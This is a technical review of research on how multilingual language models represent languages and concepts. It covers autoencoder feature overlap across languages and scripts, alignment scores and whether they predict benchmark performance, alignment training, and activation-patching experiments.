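Shared features in the middle layers don't seem to depend on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored features with an entropy measure like LAPE. Features were most multilingual in the middle layers in every mixture, and also in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English. Four-layer models didn't show the pattern. The models had only about 178 million parameters, and the entropy score has the weakness already described, but the study controlled the training data, unlike studies of Llama or Claude.

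*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares the concepts shared by translations with those shared by shuffled pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Translations shared more, but much of the excess came from concepts that the labelling model couldn't classify as either meaning or grammar. Some of the overlap may come from punctuation and sentence structure, which also tend to be similar in translations. The excess that the labelling model classified as meaning was largest in the early layers and fell towards the middle.

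### Language or writing system?

Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and many people type Hindi in Latin letters. If a feature represents a language or a meaning, changing the script shouldn't affect its response much.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted FLORES text in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters, with and without accent marks. They used LAPE to find the language-associated units (neurons and autoencoder features) for each version. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard index between the original and romanised sets was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was near zero. The two romanised versions of Hindi also had mostly different units. The separation persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which understand romanised text better.

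Shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap with the unshuffled text often exceeded 0.7. So these units seem to depend more on characters and common words than on sentence structure.

I don't think this shows that meanings are tied to a script. The method picks out units that fire mostly in one language, which are the ones most likely to respond to spelling, and a feature for Buddhism that worked in ten languages would never enter the comparison. The sets may also be small. Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features in the same model, an average of 36 per language. With sets that size, a few features falling just short of the cut-off could change the overlap a lot. The model has also seldom seen text romanised by a program.

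*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) avoids two of these problems by using Serbian and by comparing all the active features. Serbian is naturally written in two scripts, one of which converts exactly into the other. The test used 300 FLORES sentences and public autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B, and compared the features active at the last token. The table gives the Jaccard index averaged over all layers.

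| What differs between the two texts | Example | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script only | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording only | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language only | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Everything except meaning | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

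Script mattered least here. If both sentences activate the same number of features, an index of 0.39 means that 56% of the features active on the English sentence are also active on the Russian paraphrase, compared with 23% for an unrelated sentence. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

The two studies suggest that script strongly affects the minority of units that identify a language and has a weaker effect on the rest. Serbian is an easy case, though, because models are trained on plenty of Cyrillic from Russian and their designers may well have included suitable tokens, whereas romanised Thai has neither advantage.

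### Do the labels hold up?

Counts of shared features often depend on labels, since a researcher looking for "religion" features has to search for that word. Karne tested whether labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, hold across languages. The test used features that had topic labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. One at layer 40, labeled "Olympic athletes", should fire on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in any language. It fired on the sentence in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic.

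The table gives the miss rate, the percentage of cases in which a feature failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the Serbian miss rate is about four times the English one. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Karne chose features that fire on English and Russian without requiring them to fire on Serbian. That selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, whose miss rates are almost equal at layer 16 but differ by a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four in training text.

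A miss doesn't prove that the model has lost the meaning, since a more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may fire instead. But a label derived from a feature's strongest examples describes only how the feature behaves in the languages that supply those examples. Andrylie and colleagues also found that their labels were incomplete. The labels had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, so they missed many of the weaker cases in which a feature fired. One feature the researchers classed as specific to Turkish also responded to verb endings in Romance languages.

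### What counts as active

Every count above treats a feature as either active or inactive, and autoencoders differ in how they decide which. A TopK autoencoder, like the one for Llama 3.2 1B, keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder, like those for Gemma, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Suppose a feature's raw activation is 5.0 for an English sentence and 0.9 for the Swahili one. The two languages share the feature if its threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 1.0. Activations are probably weaker in languages that the model has seen less, so a strict threshold will tend to understate sharing for those languages.

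Overlap also depends on the amount of text. Karne looked at one token, Harrasse and colleagues asked whether a feature fired anywhere in 16 tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues asked whether it fired anywhere in a paragraph. A longer passage gives each feature more chances to fire, which raises the overlap for translations and unrelated texts alike. Karne found that the order of the comparisons stayed the same when pooling, the number of features or the number active at once changed, but only the last token clearly separated each comparison from its baseline. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore not comparable.

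The autoencoder's own training data is a harder problem. Andrylie and colleagues used an autoencoder trained mainly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, which leaves out ten of their 15 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs mostly on English, although they checked that it could rebuild activations from other languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders of the same design trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, either in English alone or in many languages. The multilingual autoencoders were better for controlling a model's output language in Gemma 2 9B, with smaller gains in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's explanation is that English-only training leaves rarer languages' features weak or missing. The steering results are indirect evidence about feature counts, since good steering depends on more than which features exist.

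An autoencoder trained on little Swahili can make the overlap with English look too high or too low. It may have no features for meanings peculiar to Swahili, so the count includes only features learned from English and overstates the overlap. It may also have a feature for a meaning that Swahili represents in a slightly different direction, so the feature falls below a threshold set on English and the count understates the overlap. Any count of features also misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) therefore treats 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, the share of the vector that the autoencoder recovers, as a limit on what such an analysis can establish. Reporting that figure separately for each language would show where the counts are least reliable. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language, which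 is practical for five languages but much harder for a hundred, most of which have little text to train on.

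## Do alignment scores predict how well a model performs?

Counting shared features requires training a second network on text from every language. Embedding and neuron scores take less compute, and their published correlations with benchmark accuracy are high, about 0.90 for MEXA and 0.96 for NeuronXA. Those correlations are language-level, comparing one average per language. An item-level comparison tests whether, within one language, the model does better on the questions it aligns well. Good language-level results don't guarantee good item-level ones, and neither kind shows that alignment causes the better performance.

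### Twenty-seven scores, three tasks

The people who proposed MEXA and NeuronXA also ran the tests that validated them. Al Ali and colleagues made a broader comparison of 27 scores, although one of the pooling methods is their own. They got 25 of the scores by combining five ways of pooling a sentence (the plain mean, the position-weighted mean, the last token, the one-word English prompt and their own prompt built from five descriptions) with five ways of comparing the results (raw cosine, ANC, and retrieval by plain cosine or by either margin formula). Of the other two, DALI compares test questions instead of FLORES sentences, and the last score depends only on how the model splits text into tokens. None of the 27 uses neuron states, so the comparison can't show where NeuronXA would rank.

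They ran Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, each before and after instruction tuning, in 44 languages. For every score, they used the layer where alignment was highest. The models then did three tasks. In SIB-200, which adds topic labels to FLORES text, the models sorted passages into seven topics, following an English prompt. On Belebele, they wrote out the chosen answer, with no English in the prompt. The third task was translation between all pairs of the 44 languages.

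The best alignment score for each model correlated with topic classification performance at 0.68 to 0.98 and with Belebele accuracy at 0.70 to 0.97. For translation, the best score for how well the source language aligned with English correlated with quality at 0.63 to 0.88.

The correlations probably differ between models partly because some models' performance varies more across languages. Ministral 3, which has the highest correlations on topics and reading, scored only about 20 out of 100 on topics in Amharic, and one extreme point like that can raise a Pearson correlation considerably. Gemma 3 performs more evenly across the 44 languages, so there is less variation for an alignment score to predict.

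### Choosing a score in advance

The best of 27 correlations overstates the correlation a researcher would get by choosing a score beforehand. On Belebele with the base Qwen3, the 27 range from 0.24 to 0.92. Al Ali and colleagues found no single best score overall, but the position-weighted mean was best more often than any other pooling method, and ANC more often than any other comparison method, so they recommend combining them. ANC can't score individual sentences because it correlates values across many of them, so they suggest plain retrieval for that.

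The paper's appendix lets us check this advice. In the table, "best" is the highest correlation among all the scores, and "fixed" is the recommended pair. The table omits the instruction-tuned Ministral 3, which often failed to produce a translation.

| Model | Topics, best | Topics, fixed | Belebele, best | Belebele, fixed | Translation, best | Translation, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
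| Qwen3 14B base | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B instruct | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 14B base | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Choosing the score in advance barely weakens predictions for reading and translation, but weakens them by 0.08 to 0.28 for topic classification. The best pooling method for that task was usually the one-word English prompt, probably because the task prompt was also in English, so the score and the task both depend on how well the model handles foreign text inside English instructions. Predicting reading accuracy in an all-Swahili setting may therefore require a different score from predicting performance in an English-language app that processes Swahili.

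Even the correlations in the fixed columns are slightly inflated, because the advice came from these same results. Shared test material also raises them, since SIB-200, Belebele and the alignment scores all use FLORES text. For translation, Al Ali and colleagues could check their best settings on BOUQuET, which covers other subjects. The correlation fell by between 0.02 and 0.10 in all six models.

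The token-based score is meant for closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see. It runs Eflomal, a statistical word aligner, over parallel sentences split by the model's tokeniser, and measures how easily the tokens of one language match up with those of the other. In the five models above, it correlated with performance on topic classification at 0.17 to 0.50 and on Belebele at 0.24 to 0.59. Al Ali and colleagues call it considerably worse than the embedding scores. The gap was smaller for translation, where the correlation was 0.50 to 0.68, and in the base Gemma 3 the token-based score nearly matched the best embedding score (0.65 against 0.67).

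### Translation and the English pivot

Al Ali and colleagues measured translation quality with chrF, which counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with a human one. A Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter, so the scale depends on the script. The base Qwen3 averages about 20 when translating into Chinese and 46 into Italian, but that gap is a poor guide to which translations are better. The researchers therefore correlated alignment with chrF across source languages separately for each target language, then averaged the correlations.

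This lets them ask which alignment predicts the quality of a Swahili–Thai translation, that between Swahili and Thai or that between Swahili and English. They also mixed the two,

α × alignment(source, English) + (1 − α) × alignment(source, target),

and looked for the α that gave the highest correlation. The last column below is the weight, 1 − α, that the best mix gave to the source and target.

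| Model | Source with English | Source with target | Weight on source–target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 14B instruct | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B base | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B instruct | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 3 14B base | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B instruct | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0 |

Alignment with English predicted performance better than source–target alignment in five of the six models. In Qwen3 and Ministral 3, combining the two scores improved the prediction little or not at all. Gemma 3 is a partial exception, because its best combinations give more weight to source–target alignment. In its base model, the combination raised the correlation with performance to 0.76.

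With a fixed target language, alignment between English and the target never varies, so this method can't test the second half of a route through English. For that, Al Ali and colleagues needed a measure of quality that they could compare across target languages. They took the translation y that the model wrote for a sentence x and computed

PMI = log p(y | x) − log p(y),

averaged over the tokens of y. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The first term is how likely the model finds its translation given the source, and the second is how likely it finds the same text with no source to go on. Subtracting should remove most of what makes text in one language easier to predict than text in another. It is a rough tool, because the model is grading its own work and may have memorised some of the FLORES sentences.

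Al Ali and colleagues then jointly fitted weights for three alignments over all the language pairs: source with English, English with target, and source with target. The best weighted combinations correlated with PMI at 0.68 to 0.91, and the weight on the direct source–target alignment was at most 0.12. They interpret this as new evidence that models pivot through English.

A simpler explanation also fits these results: the model never goes through English, and the quality of a Swahili–Thai translation depends on how well it reads Swahili and how well it writes Thai. Alignment with English is a fair proxy for general ability in a language, so the Swahili–English and English–Thai scores would together predict translation quality, and the Swahili–Thai score would add little, as the pivot hypothesis also predicts. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need language pairs where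 the direct route and the route through English lead to different predictions.

Al Ali and colleagues tried something close to this with seven pairs of related languages, including Czech–Slovak, Danish–Norwegian and Urdu–Hindi, for which going through English would make little sense. The result reversed, with the direct alignment taking 84% to 88% of the weight in the three base models. The mixes correlated with PMI at 0.77 to 0.90. This suggests the models don't always use English. But seven pairs in both directions make only 14 data points, and the researchers chose among many scores and weights to fit them. The best-fitting scores were raw cosine in Qwen3 and Ministral 3 and the token-based score in Gemma 3. Shared spelling makes tokens easier to match and translations easier to copy, which may explain some of the correlation.

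### From languages to single questions

Alignment scores can correlate strongly with accuracy across languages even when alignment is unrelated to whether the model answers any single question correctly. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages.

| | Aligned questions | Of these, right | Other questions | Of these, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language A | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
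| Language B | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Within each language, the model is exactly as accurate on the questions it fails to align as on those it aligns. Comparing the two languages still makes alignment look like a perfect predictor of accuracy, because language A has both more aligned questions and more right answers. Pooling all 200 questions would also hide the within-language result. The model answers 82% of the aligned questions correctly and 58% of the others, but this gap arises because most of the aligned questions are in language A, where the model is more accurate.

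In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) designed the Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI, to score single multiple-choice questions. Each question has a premise P and several options. They join the premise to every option in both languages and take the last token's hidden state for each combination. Let S_ij be the cosine similarity between the English text with option i and the French text with option j. Then

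DALI = 1 if S_ii > S_ij for every i and every j ≠ i, and 0 otherwise.

The example for DALI has the premise "I am a cat" and the endings "Meow!" and "Woof!". The question passes if the English text ending in "Meow!" is closer to the French text ending in "Miaou!" than to the one ending in "Ouaf!", and the English text ending in "Woof!" is closer to the "Ouaf!" text than to the "Miaou!" one. Strict DALI also requires each matched pair to be more similar than the two English texts are to each other and than the two French texts are to each other. DALI and Strict DALI apply the distinction between weak and strong alignment to a single question.

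DALI is much noisier on a two-option benchmark because more questions pass by chance. If the similarities were random, a two-option question would pass DALI one time in four and a four-option question one time in 256. MEXA computed on the premises of 500 questions has a chance pass rate of one in 999.

Strict DALI has the opposite problem. One Italian question narrowly passed DALI, with similarities of 0.766 and 0.770 for the matched pairs and 0.762 and 0.758 for the mismatched pairs. But the two English texts, which shared their whole premise, had a similarity of 0.938, and the two Italian texts had a similarity of 0.984. Both values are far above those of the matched pairs, so the question failed strict DALI, as nearly every question in that benchmark did.

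In the first version of the paper, Ravisankar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks. Across 81 languages, accuracy on Belebele had a correlation of 0.84 with average DALI and 0.70 with strict DALI. On XStoryCloze, which asks which of two endings is right for a short story, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.88 across 10 languages. On XCOPA, which asks for the likelier of two causes or effects of an event, they were 0.54 and −0.09 across eight languages. With only eight languages, a correlation of 0.54 could easily arise by chance, and the −0.09 means little because almost no question passed strict DALI in any language.

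For the item-level test, Ravisankar and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in English, to exclude those it can't answer at all, and split them by whether it was also right in the other language. On Belebele in Chinese, the share of questions passing DALI was 13 percentage points higher among those the model got right in both languages than among those it got right only in English. The difference was positive in 75 of the 81 languages. XStoryCloze and XCOPA showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that reading comprehension depends on finding matching meanings in a text, whereas the other two tasks depend more on reasoning. To check whether Belebele's four answer options explained the contrast, they cut its questions to three options and then two, and the effect remained.

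The 2026 revision is more positive. It adds the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, and covers 24 languages. Questions that the model got right in both languages were better aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant. If alignment were unrelated to accuracy, about half of the 33 differences would be positive and one or two would be significant, so this is evidence of a real but small association. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same questions and the same English answers.

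Question difficulty could still explain some of the link between alignment and performance. A model is more likely to fail in Swahili on questions it only just gets right in English, and if those questions are also longer or more awkwardly worded, it may align them worse. Ravisankar and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that they had not adjusted for difficulty, length or subject.

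DALI's language-level results held up in only some other models. Al Ali and colleagues found correlations with Belebele of 0.90 in the base Ministral 3 and 0.81 in the instruction-tuned Qwen3, but 0.24 in the base Qwen3 and 0.13 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Their version of DALI is easier to pass because it checks only the correct option. If most languages pass it, their scores would vary little, which could explain the low correlations, but nobody has checked. Last-token pooling doesn't explain them, because plain retrieval also used the last token and its correlation was about 0.81 in both Qwen3 models and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3.

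### Translating into English and out of it

Ravisankar and colleagues also used COMET to score translations by Llama 3.1 8B. Alignment with English, computed by MEXA on FLORES, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of translation from English into other languages and at 0.68 with translation into English. On Belebele passages, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.57. Individual passages that passed the MEXA test also tended to get better translations, in 75 of 81 languages when translating from English and in 68 of 81 when translating into English.

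Alignment scores correlate more strongly with translation quality into Swahili than into English. One proposed explanation is that the model's strong English lets it write a fluent translation even when it represents the source badly. But alignment scores come from text the model reads, and translating into English tests how well it reads Swahili. If similar representations of the input improved translation, the correlation should be higher for translation into English. A common cause seems more likely, since languages with plenty of training text have both good alignment and good output.

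Two features of the measurement could also produce the gap. The model writes English well, so the quality of its translations into English varies less across source languages, which usually lowers a correlation. COMET also relies on a multilingual encoder, and it may score decent translations too low in languages the encoder was barely trained on, which are mostly the languages with low alignment.

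### What else could produce the correlation?

The amount of training text is the obvious candidate, since more text could improve a language's alignment and its accuracy separately. A partial correlation shows how much of a relation survives such a common cause. If x is alignment, y is accuracy and z is the amount of text,

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

A raw correlation of 0.90 between alignment and accuracy is compatible with a weak direct link. In an invented example where each also has a correlation of 0.93 with the amount of training text in a language, the partial correlation controlling for text is (0.90 − 0.865) / (1 − 0.865), or 0.26. Neither Al Ali and colleagues nor Ravisankar and colleagues report adjusting for the amount of text. This would be hard for their models, since developers rarely publish how much text they used in each language.

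Alignment scores could still be useful for roughly forecasting how well a model performs in Swahili even if their partial correlation with performance were zero, because the forecast doesn't require knowing why the two are related. The reason does matter to anyone who wants to improve the model by improving its alignment.

Tokenisation also affects both alignment scores and performance, and the 27-score comparison contains direct evidence for this. The Eflomal score predicts translation quality fairly well, although it is computed without using the network. In some languages, the tokeniser cuts long words into fragments with no meaning of their own, which gives the model poorer input for every task and makes pooled sentence vectors less informative. Script matters partly for the same reason, because languages in rarer scripts tend to have fewer and shorter tokens in the vocabulary.

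The test sets can also create a correlation. A badly translated FLORES passage lowers the alignment score and makes the Belebele questions about it harder, so both scores drop for reasons unrelated to the model.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows that a plausible result can have such problems. Rahbar trained probes on the hidden states of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual decoder-only model, to tell sentences with correct subject–verb agreement from sentences with an error, in 17 languages. A probe trained on one language tended to do worse on another the more the two languages differed in grammar (correlation −0.66). We would expect this pattern if the model shared grammar between related languages.

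But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even on their own language. These are four of the five languages most different from the rest of the sample, so probe quality fell with distance, as transfer did (a correlation of −0.74). Without them, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened to −0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Rahbar doesn't conclude that half the effect was an artefact, because removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which alone weakens a correlation. Nobody can separate the two explanations with this sample. Rahbar also couldn't tell why the probes failed, but lists the language's share of the training text, tokenisation and real differences in grammar as possible causes.

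The same reasoning applies to embedding scores. If the method for making sentence vectors works badly in Amharic, a low alignment score for Amharic could come from poor vectors rather than poor alignment in the model. To check, researchers would need to test the vectors within Amharic, for example by measuring whether paraphrases land close together, and report the result beside the cross-lingual score.

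Rahbar also warns against treating language pairs as independent evidence. The 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them. Rahbar added the direction learned from one language to the model's hidden states while it read another, and measured how much this strengthened its preference for correct sentences. The effect seemed to weaken with distance between the languages, with p = 0.0006 if all 272 pairs counted as separate evidence. Rahbar then shuffled the language labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a trend at least as strong. This test, which treats languages rather than pairs as the unit of evidence, gave p = 0.155, so the trend could easily be chance.

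Al Ali and colleagues' PMI analysis covers 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs, and each language appears in 86 of them. The correlations may well be right, but their precision depends on the number of languages rather than the number of pairs. Hindi and Urdu, or Spanish and Portuguese, aren't fully independent either, so the effective sample size is smaller than 44.

### Does raising alignment raise performance?

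If alignment helps, increasing it while changing little else should improve a model. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) tried this on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first found that, across languages, retrieval accuracy in the middle layers before fine-tuning correlated with how well each model later transferred a task to languages not used in fine-tuning (0.56 for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen).

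The task was slot filling, which means picking out details such as times and places from a request. Liu and Niehues trained the models on it in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and tested them in 15 other languages. In the alignment version, they alternated training steps on the task with steps that made the middle layer's averaged hidden states more similar for translations and less similar for other sentence pairs. These steps used English sentences and their translations in Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog, with only a few hundred sentences for the languages with the least data. The table gives retrieval accuracy averaged over layers and language pairs, and F1 scores for slot filling.

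| Model | Training | Retrieval accuracy | F1, 5 practised languages | F1, 15 other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | Task only | 39.4 | 76.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 | Task and alignment | 73.2 | 77.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Task only | 20.9 | 76.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Task and alignment | 20.5 | 77.0 | 55.3 |

In Llama, retrieval accuracy nearly doubled and the F1 score in the other languages rose by 1.5 points. The F1 gain was larger (3.8 points) in the five languages with parallel sentences and smaller in those with non-Latin scripts. In Qwen, the F1 score rose slightly more than in Llama, but retrieval accuracy didn't rise at all. Liu and Niehues think Qwen's retrieval accuracy started too low, with many languages at 0%, for the improvement to show in the average.

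The mismatch was reversed in translation, where Qwen's alignment improved but its performance did not. Alignment training raised its retrieval accuracy from 38.8% to 75.6%, although some of the retrieval sentences had been in its training data. Its COMET score for translating from English into three languages not included in the training stayed at 76.9. In the translation directions that were included, its score fell from 78.4 to 77.6. Llama's score for new languages rose from 79.6 to 80.7.

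The training helped modestly, though not everywhere, but the gains don't track the change in alignment. They may not come from alignment at all, because the alignment steps also give the model extra training on Welsh and Swahili sentences, and Liu and Niehues compare mainly against models without that extra training.

*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* provides part of the missing control. The researchers further trained XLM-R, a small encoder, on up to 100,000 parallel sentences in one of four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Kazakh–Korean). They used every combination of three objectives: bringing the representations of translated sentences closer together, doing the same for translated words, and filling in missing words. They then trained each model to tag parts of speech and sort sentences by topic, using English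 examples, and tested it in nine languages.

When task training changed the whole network, prior alignment hardly mattered, and accuracy moved by between −0.04 and +0.04 in every combination. When training changed only a final classifying layer, the effect depended on the task. Sentence alignment raised topic accuracy by 0.10 to 0.15 for all four language pairs, from 0.72, but word alignment alone lowered it by as much as 0.20. For tagging, the biggest gains, 0.06 to 0.10, came from training the model to fill in missing words, with no alignment objective. On that task, at least, more exposure to the languages helped more than alignment did.

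The title is therefore too pessimistic for one case and about right for the rest. Even in the successful case, alignment achieved nothing that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't. The unaligned network reached 0.88 on topics once its other layers were also trained, about the same as the best aligned and frozen network.

The researchers explain the failures through gradients, the directions in which each objective pushes the network's weights. A small alignment step of size η changes the task's error by about −η (g_a · g_t), where g_a is the alignment gradient and g_t is the task gradient. For tagging, the two gradients were often nearly at right angles or slightly opposed, so alignment training did little for the task or harmed it. For topic classification, they pointed in more similar directions. But in a network with 270 million weights, the gradients of two unrelated objectives would usually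 be close to right angles anyway. The finding is therefore consistent with alignment and tagging being largely unrelated, and is weaker evidence that they compete.

It is also uncertain how much alignment improved. The average cosine between translations mostly rose by less than 0.02. Spanish–English started at about 0.98 in a crowded vector space, which left almost no room to show a change. Retrieval accuracy improved for many language pairs but not all.

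The timing of alignment may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Liu and Niehues alternated alignment with the task, so the model had to keep translations close together while it learned. In the encoder experiment, alignment came first, and training the whole network on English afterwards could have undone it, which would explain why the gains survived only when the network was frozen. The models also differ in size and type, and neither experiment controls for how much text the model had already seen in each language. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same sentences with the same objective, but shuffle the translation pairs for one copy. Extra exposure to the language could not then explain any advantage for the correctly paired copy.

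## Does moving a meaning between languages change what the model says?

Training a model to align its languages also trains it further on those languages, so either could cause a gain in performance. Activation patching avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights. A researcher runs the model on one text, copies one of its internal vectors, and inserts the copy at a chosen point while the model processes a different text. If the output changes, the inserted vector caused the change. Similarity scores and counts of active features can't show causation, since the model may never use the vectors or features they compare.

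### Putting a mill in place of a skirt

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a translation from Estonian to French. The prompt lists five Estonian words with their French translations, then gives "seelik" (skirt) and leaves the French blank. Without interference, a competent model writes "jupe".

In separate runs, the same model translates "mill" between other languages, for example from Spanish into English ("molino") and from Polish into Russian ("młyn"). The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of each of these words, from a middle layer j up to the final layer, and average the recordings. During the Estonian run, they overwrite the hidden state at the last token of "seelik" with the average:

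hₖ(seelik) ← ½ [hₖ(molino) + hₖ(młyn)], for every layer k from j to the last.

The patch works if the model now writes "moulin", the French for "mill".

The position of the patch matters because the hidden state at "molino" can reflect that word and the examples before it, but not the blank that follows. This state contains what the model has to translate. The model writes its answer at the final position, which has to get that information through attention. The rest of the Estonian prompt is unchanged, so it still sets French as the output language.

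The averaging matters too. With one source language and a patch that starts in the first layers, the experiment would be almost the same as typing "molino" into the Estonian prompt. A model with a separate dictionary for every pair of languages could pass by translating from Spanish into French. The average of a Spanish and a Polish vector belongs to neither language. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part c, which is the same in every language, and a language part, s for Spanish or p for Polish. The average is then

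½ [(c + s) + (c + p)] = c + ½ (s + p),

which keeps the concept at full strength and halves each language part. If the vectors have no common part, the average is only a blend of weakened language-specific vectors.

If the model writes "moulin", its later layers can turn the averaged vector into French, even though the vector came from prompts with no Estonian or French in them. This wouldn't show that the model reads Estonian well, because the patch replaces the Estonian word. It also wouldn't show that the early layers handle Spanish and Polish in the same way, or that the model could do this with a whole sentence. The model might recognise the word from the half-strength Spanish vector alone, so an average over many languages is better evidence than an average over two.

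### Which language, then which word

The test comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They started with a simpler patch in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the final position of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs.

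| Layer patched | What the model mostly wrote |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A patch at layer 12 changes the output language but not the word, so by then the final position already encodes the output language. It encodes the word only from about layer 16. The order may depend on the task, because Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse when models recalled facts.

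This result fits two accounts of translation. The model may represent the concept and the language separately and combine them at the end. Or it may represent "book" only as the German "Buch" and use a procedure specific to German and Italian. Averaging over languages can distinguish these accounts, since a procedure built for one pair should work poorly on an average of language-specific vectors.

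Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from several translation prompts, then inserted them into a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon", at the position of the French word. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote the Chinese for "book". When it began later, the model wrote the Chinese for "lemon", presumably because information about the French word had already reached the final position. The averaged vectors even improved the model's translations. The pattern held in six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B, and a model given an averaged vector could also write a definition of the concept.

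It is a little surprising that averaging helps, because if the vectors share a concept part, the average should work only about as well as a vector from one language.

### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner and colleagues found a partial explanation by reading the patched translations. In their main experiment, they studied when shared concepts emerge, using 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The snapshots were taken over 4 trillion tokens of training, the first after about 48 billion, a little over 1%.

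They chose 398 nouns, many of them abstract, from a set with human translations. Earlier work had used about 100 concepts that were easy to picture. For a French-to-English prompt, they averaged vectors from 42 combinations of languages other than English and French, and patched in the average from layer 10 onwards. They counted a translation as correct only if the whole word matched, because "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token.

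From early in training, patched translations into most languages were at least as accurate as the model's ordinary translation of the same word. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts appear early and then improve.

Their controls make this more convincing. One replaces the averaged vectors with vectors from prompts that only copy an English word. At least half of the early training text was English, so if the model first learned separate concepts for each language, the English vectors should have worked far better early in training. They worked best for writing English, but the averaged vectors weren't far behind, and for writing Chinese and Russian the averaged vectors were as good or better.

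In another control, the vector came from a prompt with the same pair of languages as the patched one, and only the word differed. Accuracy was then equal to or lower than in ordinary translation, which suggests that the patch doesn't completely remove the influence of the original prompt.

A weakness of the comparison with ordinary translation is that EuroLLM had no Swahili in its training data and mostly fails to translate from it. A patch into a Swahili-to-English prompt replaces an unfamiliar word with a concept the model can use, so accuracy should rise even if the patch does nothing remarkable. Comparing output languages is more informative. The gain from patching was largest for English, then Chinese, then Russian, which suggests the model is better at turning shared concepts into words in some languages than in others.

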